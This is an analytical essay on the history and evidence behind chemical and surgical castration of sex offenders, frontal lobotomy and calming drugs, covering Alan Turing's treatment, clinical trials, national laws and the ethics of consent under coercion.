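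The first drug doctors used to suppress sex offenders' testosterone was oestrogen, in the 1940s. Like testosterone, it slows the hypothalamus and pituitary, so the pituitary releases less luteinising hormone and the testicles make less testosterone. It also makes men grow breasts and raises the risk of blood clots. In 1966 doctors at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore began using medroxyprogesterone, a synthetic relative of progesterone, which lowers testosterone through the same feedback and also speeds up its breakdown in the liver.

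West German researchers started using cyproterone the same year. It lowers testosterone production too, but it also blocks the receptors that testosterone activates, so the remaining testosterone has less effect. Doctors in Detroit later planned to compare the drug with brain surgery. High doses can damage the liver and, over years, raise the risk of meningioma, a usually benign tumour of the brain's lining.

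The newer drugs lower testosterone by acting on the pituitary. GnRH agonists, such as leuprolide and triptorelin, stimulate it as the natural hormone does, but continuously rather than in pulses. Testosterone rises for a week or two. Then the pituitary stops responding, luteinising hormone falls sharply, and testosterone drops to the level of a castrated man. Doctors usually add a second drug to counter the initial surge. A GnRH antagonist, such as degarelix, blocks the pituitary's receptors from the start, so testosterone falls to castration level within three days without a surge.

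Lowering testosterone this far commonly causes hot flushes, weight gain and bone loss, and it can cause depression and diabetes. Doctors therefore need to check bone density and blood regularly. After the last dose, most men's testosterone recovers over weeks or months, though recovery can be slow or incomplete in older men and after long treatment. Lost bone and enlarged breasts may not return to normal. Sexual drive returns as testosterone recovers, and Cochrane's reviewers mention a rebound with some of the drugs. This reversibility makes the treatment easier to justify than surgery, but it protects the public only while the man keeps taking the drugs.

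Officials and journalists often also call treatment with SSRIs, a group of antidepressants, "chemical castration". SSRIs act on serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, and don't shut down testosterone production. Doctors prescribe them to sex offenders because they can reduce obsessive thoughts and, as a side effect, sexual desire.

### Alan Turing and the wrong goal

In January 1952 the mathematician Alan Turing reported a burglary at his house near Manchester. While investigating, the police learned of his sexual relationship with Arnold Murray, a 19-year-old man. Sex between men was a crime in England, even in private, and Turing pleaded guilty to gross indecency. In March the court gave him a year's probation instead of prison, on condition that he accept treatment at the Manchester Royal Infirmary.

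Doctors gave Turing synthetic oestrogen, first as pills and then as an implant. He became impotent and grew breasts. He wrote to his friend Philip Hall that he was supposed to return to normal afterwards, and added, "I hope they're right." He also lost the security clearance he needed to advise the government's codebreakers. He died of cyanide poisoning in June 1954, and the coroner recorded suicide. The hormone treatment, which people often blame for his death, had ended more than a year earlier, and the philosopher Jack Copeland has argued that the death may have been an accident.

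The treatment had scientific support. In 1949 the British doctors Frederick Golla and Sessions Hodge had described oestrogen in *The Lancet* as a way to suppress the sex drive of sexual offenders. Earlier, some American doctors had given homosexual men testosterone on the theory that they lacked it, but in several of the men it strengthened their existing desire. Medical interest in homosexuality was partly meant to be merciful. Thibaut and colleagues describe how reformers such as Havelock Ellis and Magnus Hirschfeld presented homosexuality as a medical matter to counter the view that it was sinful.

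Turing's treatment succeeded by the standard of the follow-up studies, because he completed it and no court convicted him again. The mistake was to treat sex between men as something to suppress, when it harmed nobody. A large randomised trial would not have exposed this mistake either, because it would only have measured more precisely how well oestrogen suppressed the activity. England and Wales legalised sex between men over 21 in 1967, the American Psychiatric Association dropped homosexuality from its list of disorders in 1973, and Turing received a royal pardon in 2013.

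Other homosexual men were also treated as sex offenders. A West German study of 39 men who had agreed to surgical castration listed six of them only as homosexuals, alongside rapists and men who had abused children. Those six could not reverse the operation when public opinion changed. This is not an argument against treating men who abuse children, because the abuse harms children whatever the public thinks of it. But the doctors of 1952 used the same drug, the same kind of court order and the same word, "offender", for homosexual men and child abusers.

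### Trials of the drugs

Much of the early evidence for the drugs came from case series. In 1998 Ariel Rösler and Eliezer Witztum reported on 30 men in Israel who had monthly injections of triptorelin. Abnormal sexual behaviour fell from about five incidents a month to none, but the men supplied the figures themselves.

*Drug treatments for sexual offenders or those at risk of offending*, a 2015 review by Cochrane, an organisation that evaluates medical evidence, found seven controlled trials with 138 participants in total. The trials were all more than 20 years old, and none tested a GnRH drug or an SSRI. Only two reported whether participants reoffended. In one of these, none of the ten men who had medroxyprogesterone injections and psychological treatment reoffended, while one man in the group that had only psychological treatment did.

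In the other study, 3 of 15 men reoffended on medroxyprogesterone tablets plus psychological treatment, compared with 6 of 12 on psychological treatment alone. If the drug had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in nine. All five men in a third group, assigned to the tablets alone, dropped out immediately, even though a court had ordered them into treatment. The reviewers drew no firm conclusion about whether the drugs reduce offending, and were troubled that many jurisdictions mandate treatment on so little evidence.

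In the best trial since then, a Swedish study titled *Effect of Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Antagonist on Risk of Committing Child Sexual Abuse*, Landgren, Malki and colleagues (2020) recruited 52 men with pedophilic disorder through a telephone helpline. The trial was double-blind, with half the men randomly assigned to injections of degarelix and half to a placebo. The researchers scored each man's risk from 0 to 15 based on pedophilic disorder, sexual preoccupation, poor self-regulation, low empathy, and his own rating of what he might do if he could get away with it. After two weeks, the average score had fallen from 7.4 to 4.4 on degarelix and from 7.8 to 6.6 on placebo. The drug's advantage over placebo was 1.8 points at two weeks and 2.2 at ten weeks.

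This is good evidence that degarelix quickly reduces sexual desire, but much weaker evidence that it prevents abuse. A man scored zero for sexual preoccupation if his sexual desire was abnormally low, so a drug that suppresses desire improves the score almost by definition. The clear improvements were in sexual preoccupation and pedophilic disorder. Self-regulation and empathy did not change, and the fall in the men's ratings of their own risk was too small to rule out chance. Blinding must also have been imperfect, since a man on degarelix could notice that his desire had gone.

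Still, 20 of the 26 men on the drug reported better sexual attitudes or behaviour, and 23 reported unwanted physical effects. Two of them had suicidal thoughts, although *The Off-Label Use of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors for Sexual Behavior Management* notes that a later analysis found no significant difference from placebo. A trial that measured actual abuse would need years of follow-up and far more men. It would also miss most offences, because prosecutors charge only an estimated 1% of people who sexually abuse children.

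*Medical Management of Problematic Sexual Arousal for People With a Sexual Conviction* (Winder, Grubin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 evaluation in English prisons that used a questionnaire about sexual compulsivity. Over three months, scores fell by 29.5% in men on antiandrogens (drugs, such as cyproterone, that counter testosterone) and by 31.4% in men on SSRI antidepressants. Scores did not change significantly in untreated prisoners, even in those who started with high scores, so regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation. But the treated men had asked for the drugs and knew they were taking them. The antidepressants did as well as the hormonal drugs, which have harsher side effects. Researchers were setting up a randomised trial of the SSRI fluoxetine in July 2026, according to Nottingham Trent University's *Challenges and progress in the medical management of problematic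 sexual arousal* (2026).

When Shabana Mahmood, then Britain's justice secretary, announced an expansion of the prison programme in 2025, she cited studies showing a 60% reduction in reoffending, according to the South China Morning Post. Neither the seven trials that Cochrane's reviewers found nor the Swedish trial, which did not use reoffending as an outcome, can support that figure.

### Violence without a sexual motive

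There is little evidence that castration or hormone-suppressing drugs reduce violence unrelated to sexual drive. Some of the castrated Californians later committed other crimes, and 20 of the 24 castrated Germans who reoffended sexually had also committed non-sexual offences. Only one of the seven trials in Cochrane's review measured anger or aggression. In the Swedish trial, near-total loss of testosterone did not change self-regulation. These results fit the weak link between ordinary testosterone levels and aggression in men.

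The drugs may not suit most sex offenders. Thibaut and colleagues stress that most have no paraphilic disorder, the diagnosis for persistent sexual interests that cause harm or distress. According to the National Herald's *UK to commence chemical castration of sex offenders*, the sentencing review behind Britain's expansion also warned that the treatment would not be relevant to some offenders, such as rapists motivated by power and control. Lowering sexual desire may not stop these men from offending.

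### Laws from California to Louisiana

In 1996 California became the first American state to require chemical castration. Judges may order it as a condition of parole after a first serious sexual offence against a child under 13, and must do so after a second. Treatment with medroxyprogesterone or its equivalent starts before release and continues until the authorities decide that the man no longer needs it. He can choose surgery instead.

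Eight more states, including Florida, Georgia, Montana and Texas, soon passed laws on chemical or surgical castration. Some of these laws did not require a psychiatrist to examine the offender first. Without an examination, nobody can tell whether a man's crimes came from the sex drive that the drug suppresses. Georgia and Oregon later repealed their laws, and Alabama passed one in 2019.

Texas allows only surgical castration, and only for repeat offenders who request it. Its parole board may not make the operation a condition of release. In 2024, Louisiana began allowing judges to order surgical castration for people convicted of certain aggravated sex crimes against children under 13, if a medical expert finds it appropriate. Someone who refuses can face three to five more years in prison. Because removing the testicles sterilises a man, Louisiana's law may revive the questions about irreversible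 operations that the Supreme Court left open in *Skinner v. Oklahoma*.

Poland introduced compulsory treatment for some offenders in 2010, and South Korea followed in 2011. South Korea's constitutional court largely upheld the law in 2015 but objected that a judge might order treatment many years before a prisoner's release, with no way to check later whether he still needed it. When Indonesia authorised chemical castration in 2016, its medical association said doctors should not carry it out. Madagascar went furthest, introducing surgical castration in 2024 for people who rape children under 10.

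### The British programme

The programme that Mahmood expanded began in 2009 at Whatton, an English prison for men convicted of sexual offences, after a psychiatrist there suggested it. Its doctors prescribe SSRIs to men with obsessive sexual thoughts and antiandrogens to men with excessive sexual drive. They seldom use GnRH drugs, partly because of the cost. The main aim is to relieve the patient's distress, and any reduction in risk to others is a secondary benefit. BMJ Group's *Medication in men who have committed sex offences* likewise describes a service meant to treat a health problem rather than to reduce reoffending.

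Ministers have presented chemical suppression mainly as crime prevention. In the UK government's *More sex offenders given chemical suppressants* (2025), the new justice secretary, David Lammy, said that every tool was meant to keep communities safe. A pilot in four prisons, meant to let men continue treatment after release, would expand to 20 prisons and give about 6,400 offenders access. In *Sexual Offences*, a statement from November, justice minister Richards (2025) called the expansion the first step towards a national rollout and confirmed that the government was still considering making treatment compulsory.

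Progress has been slower than the announcements suggested. According to *Pathways to Effective Treatment for Individuals Convicted of Sexual Offences*, a paper from June 2026, the wider service was available in 12 prisons. In July, Lammy was still defending the expansion and the government was still examining whether to make treatment compulsory (Madsen, 2026, *Pædofile kastreres*). Men can still lose their treatment on release, when they again have the opportunity to offend, because family doctors are often reluctant to prescribe SSRIs for an unlicensed use.

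Winder and colleagues, some of whom run or evaluate the service, oppose compulsory treatment. They think it could damage patients' trust in their doctors, put men off seeking help and perhaps increase reoffending. It would also be hard to check whether a man was taking his tablets, or to decide when he could stop.

### Consent and the offer of release

Hardly any doctor would castrate a competent patient who refuses. The harder question is whether to castrate a prisoner who agrees in order to be released. In the Danish study of violent offenders, the men who accepted castration spent an average of two years in detention, while those who refused spent eight. Critics argue that nobody can consent freely when refusing could mean six more years in detention. Weinberger and colleagues also give the opposing argument that it is wrong to deny a man facing possible lifelong detention the one treatment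 that might free him.

Philosophers often approach this by asking what would happen to the man if nobody made the proposal. It is an offer if he would rightly stay in prison, and a threat if he would otherwise go free. Louisiana's extra years for refusing look like a threat. California's condition is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether the man would have received parole without it. Calling a proposal an offer does not settle the question, because a government can make its offers more attractive by lengthening sentences or making prisons worse.

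In *Coercion, Incarceration, and Chemical Castration* (2013), the philosopher Thomas Douglas and colleagues granted, for the sake of argument, that a prisoner's consent to chemical castration is invalid. But they argued that doctors require consent largely to protect autonomy, a person's ability to direct his own life. Prison severely restricts autonomy by controlling where a man goes, whom he sees and how he spends his day. Chemical castration takes away some sexual options, but it may let him leave prison and may free him from urges that he himself rejects and that keep disrupting his other plans. If he ends up more autonomous overall, the concern for autonomy behind the consent requirement counts in favour of the treatment.

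The argument is strongest for men like many of the Swedish volunteers, who sought help with desires they did not want. It is weaker for men who don't regard their desires as alien, and it gives little weight to the idea that people have a claim over their own bodies even when interference would leave them freer. Turing's case shows that the argument also depends on the sentence being just. Probation with oestrogen probably did leave him freer than prison would have, but the state should not have threatened him with prison. Douglas and colleagues could accept this, since they compare treatment with imprisonment without defending every imprisonment, but their argument cannot justify a treatment until someone has shown that the detention is justified.

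The international guidelines by Thibaut and colleagues adopt a Belgian ethics committee's conditions for using these drugs. A psychiatrist must diagnose a paraphilic disorder, the man must pose a significant risk of serious harm to himself or others, and he must be able to withdraw his consent. A court may order him to follow a treatment plan but should not decide what it contains. In England and Wales, neither a court nor the parole board can require the drugs. A patient may stop at any time, but some men in the programme wrongly believed that taking the drugs was a condition of their release.

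## Frontal lobotomy and the management of difficult patients

Doctors used frontal lobotomy far more broadly than castration, which they performed on men to suppress one drive in one kind of offender. Lobotomy was a treatment for mental illness in general, and calming violent or unmanageable patients was only one of its uses. Robin's *A Controlled Study of Leucotomy* (leucotomy is the British name for lobotomy) found reports of the operation for practically every diagnosis in the textbooks, including schizophrenia, depression, anxiety and obsessional neurosis. Walter Freeman, lobotomy's main American promoter, also claimed success with eczema and arthritis.

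Some doctors chose patients by symptom instead. In 1938 Freeman and the neurosurgeon James Watts looked for tension, apprehension, anxiety and agitation, all of which make the patient suffer. By 1941 another doctor had added destructiveness and restlessness, which are at least partly a problem for the staff.

In some state hospitals, violence was very common among lobotomy patients before the operation. At Rochester State Hospital in New York, staff classed 92% of one group as assaultive before lobotomy and 10% afterwards. The share in restraint fell from 58% to 4%. The hospital already considered these patients disturbed, so the figures can't show how common violence was among lobotomy patients generally.

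Doctors at Pilgrim State Hospital on Long Island wrote in 1949 that lobotomy affected "assaultiveness and negativism" most and idleness least, according to The Village Voice's *The scary days when thousands were lobotomized on Long Island*. One of their patients had broken the nose of a doctor treating him in 1936. After his lobotomy in 1948, the doctors described him as "mild, pleasant and quiet". They also operated on a 26-year-old woman with a "tension" neurosis and on a 57-year-old man with delusions of persecution, who stopped writing paranoid letters afterwards.

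In 1943, the head of a mental hospital in Devon, England, planned to select chronically ill patients "who are very difficult to nurse" for lobotomy, according to Baur (2013) in *Family influence and psychiatric care*. He said that improving patients with degraded habits would spare the nurses some very unpleasant duties. He needed consent from the relatives but not from the patients, and thought it fair to ask the relatives to help pay. After five operations, he admitted that there had been no striking success.

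### From the chimpanzees to the eye socket

In the 1880s the first psychosurgeon, the Swiss psychiatrist Gottlieb Burckhardt, destroyed strips of the brain's surface in very excitable patients to calm them. He believed that some improved but stopped because of vigorous opposition, according to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977), which contains the findings of an American national commission.

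The idea returned in August 1935, at a neurology congress in London. John Fulton and Carlyle Jacobsen of Yale described two chimpanzees trained on a memory test. Each animal saw a treat go under one of two cups, waited with the cups out of sight, and then had to choose the right one. The researchers destroyed much of the animals' frontal lobes to see the effect on their performance. One of the chimpanzees had thrown tantrums when she chose wrongly, but she stayed calm after the operation. Fulton later recalled that Egas Moniz stood up and asked why surgeons could not relieve human anxiety in the same way.

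Moniz denied that the chimpanzees had inspired him and said he had been considering an operation for years. Robin believed him, because Moniz gave the experiment less than half a page in his first book on leucotomy and ignored the calming effect. The psychologist Elliot Valenstein did not believe him, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2026), an anonymous review of Valenstein's history of lobotomy. Moniz's book is weak evidence either way, since he wrote it after the congress and cared a great deal about getting the credit.

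Egas Moniz's theory had little to do with aggression. He thought that a few dominant ideas ruled mental patients, that these ideas depended on connections between brain cells that had become fixed, and that destroying the connections would free the patient. Between November 1935 and January 1936 he and Almeida Lima operated on 20 people. Nine had depression, seven schizophrenia, two anxiety disorders and two manic depression, according to Literary Hub's *"The Miracle Cure." A Brief History of Lobotomies*. Lima drilled holes in the skull and at first injected alcohol to kill the nerve fibres. Later he used a leucotome, which cut small cores out of the white matter, the tissue containing the fibres.

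Moniz reported that seven patients had recovered, seven had improved and six were unchanged. He had followed the earliest patients for at most three months and the later ones for one. The patients came from other doctors' wards, so when some seemed apathetic after surgery, he could suggest that they might have been apathetic before. In *Prefrontal Leucotomy in the Treatment of Mental Disorders* (1937), he called leucotomy "a simple operation, always safe".

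Freeman and Watts performed their first lobotomy in September 1936 on Alice Hammatt, who had depression. *A historical overview on the rise and downfall of psychosurgery* (Porfyri and Tarantili, 2025) reports that six days later she was disoriented and agitated and had trouble speaking, but Freeman and Watts still considered the operation a success. In their standard operation, Watts made a hole in each side of the skull, pushed in a blunt instrument and swept it through the white matter without being able to see what he was cutting. They preferred to keep the patient awake and have him sing or subtract sevens from a hundred. If he did not become drowsy or confused, they often cut more, in effect using signs of brain injury to decide how much to cut.

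State hospitals rarely had a neurosurgeon, so in 1946 Freeman adopted an Italian method that did not need one. He knocked the patient out with electric shocks, drove a pointed instrument through the thin bone above each eye, and swung it to cut the brain fibres behind it. The procedure took less than ten minutes, and he used an ice pick for the first operation. Many supporters of the older operation were appalled. Fulton asked him in a letter why he didn't use a shotgun, which would be quicker. Watts ended their partnership over it. In the summer of 1952, Freeman's project in West Virginia operated on 228 patients in 12 days.

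Moniz shared the Nobel Prize in medicine in 1949. In Devon, more patients' relatives asked for lobotomies after hearing about the prize on the radio. The national commission estimated that American surgeons and psychiatrists performed about 40,000 lobotomies, most of them in the decade after 1945, although Astral Codex Ten puts the total nearer 50,000. At least 1,930 of the patients were military veterans who had the operation between April 1947 and September 1950, according to Advisory Board's *Thousands of military veterans were lobotomized after WWII* (2013), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. In England and Wales, more than 10,000 people had the operation between 1942 and 1954.

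### What the operation did to people

Every version of lobotomy cut connections between the frontal lobes and the thalamus, which relays signals to the brain's surface. People need these connections to plan, start things and hold back impulses. *Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network*, a 2026 review, lists loss of will, apathy, loss of social restraint and poor planning as the results of cutting them. A doctor writing in *The Spectator* in 1959 described patients with blunted feelings and simpler thinking, who paid more attention to immediate things than to remote ones.

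These changes could make a patient easier to live with while the illness continued. One Pilgrim patient, a 49-year-old woman, had been noisy and assaultive and had soiled herself. After surgery she was quiet, smiling and clean, but she still had hallucinations.

Four years after Freeman and Watts operated on a labourer called Frank, his brother reported that Frank washed his hands for four to six hours a day but went around in dirty clothes. Freeman and Watts were pleased that he was not aggressive. They explained that breaking the law seemed to require "some imagination, as well as some emotional driving force", and Frank no longer had enough of either. On this account, lobotomy would reduce both planned and angry aggression, but only by reducing the patient's capacity to do anything that takes planning or strong feeling.

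Lobotomy did not reliably calm patients. The British psychiatrist Ström-Olsen listed aggressiveness and irritability among its after-effects in 1946, along with selfishness, laziness, tactlessness and bad language. Some surgeons hoped that a better-placed cut would calm patients without the damage. But two researchers who examined patients' brains reported in 1949 that patients improved more when the surgeon had disconnected more of the frontal cortex, and that roughly the same cuts changed their personalities.

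The damage was easy to miss in a short interview. Rylander reported in 1947 that patients could seem quite normal on examination yet react to situations in ways they never would have before the operation. They did not notice this themselves, and when he asked whether there had been any unpleasant changes, they always said no. A doctor who relied on their answers would have recorded no harm.

In England and Wales, the operation killed about 2% of patients, or 180 people, between 1947 and 1952. Others developed epilepsy, often after a long delay. In one American group, 7.8% had seizures within six months of surgery and 12.3% within two years, so a follow-up as short as Moniz's would have missed most of these cases.

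### The evidence for lobotomy

The same Pilgrim doctors published one of the largest favourable reports, *Evaluation of Immediate and Late Results of Prefrontal Lobotomy in 600 Cases* (Worthing, Brill and Wigderson, 1951), which followed patients for one to four years. About a third (roughly 200) went home and stayed there. Of those still in hospital, about two thirds (roughly 270) improved mainly in their behaviour on the ward, for example by becoming less aggressive or destructive, or by no longer soiling themselves or refusing food. The doctors judged only about 1% to be worse. Two patients whose main problem was a psychopathic personality did not benefit, which weakly suggests that lobotomy did not treat violence in people without mental illness.

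This was a case series with one surgeon, and the same psychiatrists judged the results throughout. The doctors did not follow an untreated group for comparison. They believed that far fewer than a third of similar patients would have gone home without surgery, and they may have been right, because most of the patients had schizophrenia and discharge was rare after many years in hospital.

Others did. Robin's thesis reviews the comparison studies published by the late 1950s, and the main results on discharge were as follows.

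| Study | Out of hospital after lobotomy | Out of hospital without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friedman and colleagues, after 2 years | 37% of 254 | 2% of 100 |
| West Virginia, after 1 year | 37% of 228 | 2% of 202 |
| West Virginia, after 5 years | 31% of 71 | 52% of 71 |
| Columbia-Greystone and Rockland, after 2 to 4 years | 19% of 97 | 11% of 44 |

The first two results look overwhelming. *A Progress Study of Lobotomized and Control Patients* (Friedman and colleagues, 1951) compared lobotomy patients with people whom doctors had also selected for surgery but whose families had refused. Robin tested the figures and found that the groups, which the paper described as well matched, differed in sex, age, time in hospital and six of 26 kinds of symptom. Families who agreed to an operation may also have been keener to have the patient back, and few chronic patients could leave hospital without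 a family to take them.

Besides operating on patients in West Virginia, Freeman's team gave them lectures on how to recover, held mass meetings with their relatives, and sent 135 of the patients home, most within two weeks. Fifty of those 135 had relapsed by the end of the year. The team told families to be patient through a period of laziness and defiance, and to bring their relative back for more treatment if they could not cope. The comparison patients apparently got none of this.

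Another doctor, Powell, followed 71 of the West Virginia patients for five years and found that the comparison group had done better. That result is no more trustworthy, because Powell's comparison patients were probably less ill. They had spent less time in hospital, and their trial visits home before the study had lasted three times as long. Whether Freeman's operation seemed to help greatly or to keep people in hospital depended on the comparison group.

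The Columbia-Greystone researchers took more care, arranging patients in matched pairs, giving both groups equally intensive rehabilitation, and even bleeding the comparison patients to imitate the blood loss of surgery. Some of their choices favoured lobotomy, since they always put physically ill patients in the comparison group, along with the patient with the worse outlook from each remaining pair. Despite this advantage, chance could easily explain the difference in discharges at the later follow-up.

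Robin then matched each of 198 lobotomy patients at Runwell Hospital in Essex with someone of the same sex and similar age who had entered the hospital at about the same time and was still there on the date of the operation. If he could not find an exact match, he preferred a patient with a poorer outlook. The two groups did so similarly that he thought statistical tests were mostly unnecessary. His study was not randomised, and Runwell's doctors could have hidden a real benefit by picking the sickest patients for surgery, but a benefit as large as the one Friedman and colleagues reported would have been difficult to hide.

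The Toronto surgeon Kenneth McKenzie evaluated his own lobotomies twice. In 1946 he and a colleague reported on 27 patients and regarded only four as total failures. One of the others was a 23-year-old man who relapsed twice, wandered from home, could not keep a job for more than a few months and spent his money "foolishly", according to the Ontario broadcaster TVO. In 1964 McKenzie published a five-year study with a comparison group. Todkill (1999) recounts that, to McKenzie's surprise, discharge rates did not differ significantly between the two groups.

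There was better evidence that lobotomy changed behaviour inside the hospital. In 1954, about twelve years after an earlier study of the same operated patients, Medina and colleagues reported on 25 matched pairs. They rated 44% of the lobotomy patients as markedly improved, compared with 4% of the others. Only one of the 25 lobotomy patients had gone home, and the group had become much worse at understanding a situation as a whole. *Effects of Prefrontal Lobotomy on Patients with Severe Chronic Schizophrenia* (Jenkins and colleagues, 1954), probably an early report from the Veterans Administration's project, found that both groups improved but that the operated patients improved more and were less anxious. Robin worked out that the comparison was probably made only three months after surgery.

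None of these ratings was truly blind, because staff could see who had a shaved head and stitches. Still, lobotomy probably did make many patients quieter, since it causes apathy.

### What doctors counted as success

Hospitals mostly judged lobotomy by discharges, good behaviour and work. The Psychologist describes letters to Freeman in which patients shared his emphasis on being able to work. These goals were reasonable, but patients could meet them while still ill. In 1944 the geneticist Lionel Penrose found that only 6 of 20 lobotomy patients were still in hospital when he would have expected about 17. He warned that this was a cure only in a social sense.

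Discharge also depended on a patient's circumstances at home. Freeman followed 3,000 patients and reported in *Frontal Lobotomy 1936-1956* that the proportion living outside hospital was twice as high among private patients as among state hospital patients. Private patients may have been less ill, but they probably also had more money and more help at home.

Some reports left deaths out when they counted the patients who had become worse. *Pre-Frontal Lobotomy*, an early-1940s report on 15 patients, said that none had become worse, but two elderly patients who had died of pneumonia after the operation were "not included in this series". A British report on 50 patients also found nobody worse, although 4% had died.

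Other doctors approved of lobotomy even as they described the damage it caused. In *Clinical and EEG Investigation of Prefrontal Lobotomy Patients*, doctors at St Elizabeths Hospital in Washington judged that 21 of 23 patients had benefited, but also wrote that "an organic syndrome was substituted for the psychosis", meaning that the patients now had symptoms of brain damage instead.

The researchers Allan Mirsky and Haldor Rosvold described an extreme case in 1990, after nearly 40 years of follow-up. The patient developed schizophrenia in her second year of medical school. After 11 years in hospital, she was biting people, and staff could not approach her safely. After surgery she was extremely docile, and she never became violent again. But her doctors had operated to treat her schizophrenia, which remained. Mirsky later suggested that biting may have been one of the few forceful ways she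 had left to communicate. If so, the operation took that away without giving her a better one. It did make her safe to approach, which must have mattered to the nurses and perhaps to her, since staff can do little for a patient they cannot go near.

### The doctors' case and their critics

The strongest defence of the doctors is the state of the hospitals. In 1948 the American Psychiatric Association estimated that mental hospitals were more than 50% over capacity, and its inspectors found 29 with no psychiatrist. Mental patients occupied 55% of all hospital beds, but only 1,200 of the country's 300,000 registered nurses worked directly in psychiatric nursing. The alternatives for a violent patient were restraint, sedatives, electric shocks and insulin comas, and many lobotomy patients had already been through the last two. Doctors at Pilgrim admitted that about a quarter of their patients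 did not improve, but argued that the operation filled "a real need while we await a better treatment".

Some patients seem to have done well. One of the Pilgrim patients was a physically powerful woman of 39 who had not responded to shock treatment. She went home five months after surgery, having had more shock treatment in the meantime, and her husband could find no difference from her normal self. Harry Dannecker, an Indiana man who was suicidal before his lobotomy in 1937, was working long hours in a war factory a few years later. Such cases help explain why a doctor who had seen a few would go on operating, though they don't prove that the operation caused the recovery.

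Historians disagree about how far the circumstances of the time excuse the lobotomists. Jack Pressman and Freeman's biographer Jack El-Hai both argued that lobotomy made sense by the standards of its time. Literary Hub's *A Brief and Awful History* rejects the view that overcrowding made it defensible. The defence is stronger for the first few hundred operations than for the last few thousand. Freeman and Watts at first advised lobotomy only for patients whom other treatments had not helped, but by 1957 Freeman was recommending it within the first year of illness, when many patients still had a fair chance of recovering without it.

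Doctors had also heard objections from the start. When Freeman and Watts presented their first cases in 1936, the psychiatrist Adolf Meyer warned of "an epidemic of hasty human experimentation", although he trusted the two to be careful. In *Disappointing Results with Bilateral Prefrontal Lobotomy in Chronic Schizophrenia* (1943), Heilbrunn and Hletko reported that nine of their 11 patients had not improved at all and one had become decidedly worse. They advised against the operation for such patients. Robin later complained that enthusiastic outsiders had promoted lobotomy, since Moniz and Freeman were both neurologists with little long-term experience of psychotic patients.

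The Soviet Union banned lobotomy in 1950 on the grounds that comparison studies had shown no advantage over other treatments and that the operation caused irreversible changes in the brain. Both claims fit the better Western evidence, but the ban adds little to that evidence because Robin could find no details of the Soviet studies.

### Why lobotomy declined

The national commission attributed the steep decline in lobotomies in the 1950s to reports of harmful side effects and the arrival of psychiatric drugs. The timing suggests that the drugs mattered more. Ström-Olsen and Rylander had described the damage to personality by 1947, and most American lobotomies came after that or shortly before. The United States approved chlorpromazine, which calmed agitated patients without surgery, in 1954. The Devon hospital began using it the same year and tried it on almost every patient, whatever the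 diagnosis. The drug was cheap, and doctors could stop giving it if it did harm.

Reports of damage mainly changed how surgeons operated. From the late 1940s, many made smaller cuts or tried to see what they were cutting, hoping to spare the personality. Freeman began operating through the eye socket partly because his standard operation had left some patients very apathetic. Good comparison studies could have contributed little to lobotomy's decline, because most appeared too late. Robin published his results in 1958, the Veterans Administration's full study appeared in 1959, and McKenzie's followed in 1964.

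## Calming drugs in hospitals, prisons and care homes

Chlorpromazine, the drug that largely replaced lobotomy, was first used in surgery. The French naval surgeon Henri Laborit gave it to patients to protect them from shock during operations, and noticed that it left them awake but oddly indifferent to what was happening. In 1952 the psychiatrists Jean Delay and Pierre Deniker gave it to psychotic and manic patients at the Sainte-Anne hospital in Paris. It calmed even very excited patients without putting them to sleep.

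Delay and Deniker considered the calm a defining effect of the new class of drugs, not a side effect. Their definition included slower movement, emotional indifference and reduced aggression, as well as the relief of psychosis. Doctors have had trouble telling these effects apart ever since.

### How antipsychotics reduce aggression

Nearly all antipsychotics block D2 receptors, through which the chemical messenger dopamine acts on brain cells. Dopamine helps the brain mark events as important. According to one influential theory, too much dopamine activity makes trivial events, such as a neighbour's cough, seem full of meaning, and the patient forms delusions to explain them. Blocking the receptors weakens that sense of importance. If a man attacks his neighbour because he believes the neighbour is poisoning him, a drug that weakens the belief also weakens his reason to attack.

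D2 receptors also help control movement, so a high dose can make patients stiff, slow and shaky, as in Parkinson's disease. In 2000 Shitij Kapur and colleagues scanned the brains of 22 patients who had started taking haloperidol, another early antipsychotic. Patients were more likely to improve once the drug occupied about 65% of their D2 receptors, but movement problems became likely above about 78%, which left a narrow margin. Chlorpromazine and several other antipsychotics also block histamine receptors, which makes people sleepy.

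The drugs can weaken motivation too. Pharmacologists used to screen for new antipsychotics by training rats to run to safety when a sound warned of an electric shock. Rats on chlorpromazine ignored the sound but still ran when the shock came, so they were able to move but did less to avoid the shock.

A patient on an antipsychotic may therefore become less aggressive because he is less psychotic, because he is drowsy, or because he is too slow or indifferent to act. Most rating scales cannot distinguish these causes. The Modified Overt Aggression Scale, which many trials use, scores verbal aggression, damage to property, self-harm and attacks on others, with the most weight on attacks. A patient who sleeps all day scores zero, the same as one who has lost his delusions. Some scales for agitation also count uncooperativeness as a symptom, so a patient's score can improve just because he stops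 arguing with the staff.

Scales can also mislead in the other direction. Antipsychotics often cause akathisia, an unpleasant restlessness that makes it hard to sit still. Staff may mistake it for agitation and raise the dose, which makes the restlessness worse. To find out what a drug is doing, researchers need to measure psychosis, sleepiness and movement separately, and preferably also whether the patient still does things he enjoys.

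### Drugs as punishment

In the late 1960s, staff at two California institutions, Atascadero State Hospital, which held mentally disordered offenders, and the prison medical facility in Vacaville, injected fully conscious men with succinylcholine. The drug has no calming effect. It paralyses muscles by overstimulating the points where nerves connect to them, and anaesthetists use it in surgery on patients who are already unconscious. Within a minute of the injection, the man could not move or breathe, and for a minute or two he felt that he was suffocating. While he lay there, a member of staff told him to stop the behaviour that had led to the injection.

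The staff called this aversion therapy. They used it on about 90 patients at Atascadero and 64 prisoners at Vacaville, for offences that included violence and, at Atascadero, failing to cooperate with treatment. If it worked, it did so through terror, as a beating might. In *Mackey v. Procunier* (1973), a prisoner said he had agreed to electric shock treatment but not to succinylcholine. A federal appeals court let his case proceed and said that such treatment, if proved, could raise serious questions about cruel punishment and "impermissible tinkering with the mental processes".

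Soviet psychiatrists gave antipsychotics to people who often had no psychosis. They diagnosed many political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", a supposed slow form of the illness whose symptoms could include "delusions of reformism". Courts then sent the dissidents to special psychiatric hospitals run by the interior ministry, with no fixed release date. Robert van Voren, a human rights campaigner who wrote a history of the practice, estimates that about a third of Soviet political prisoners in the 1970s and early 1980s were in mental hospitals.

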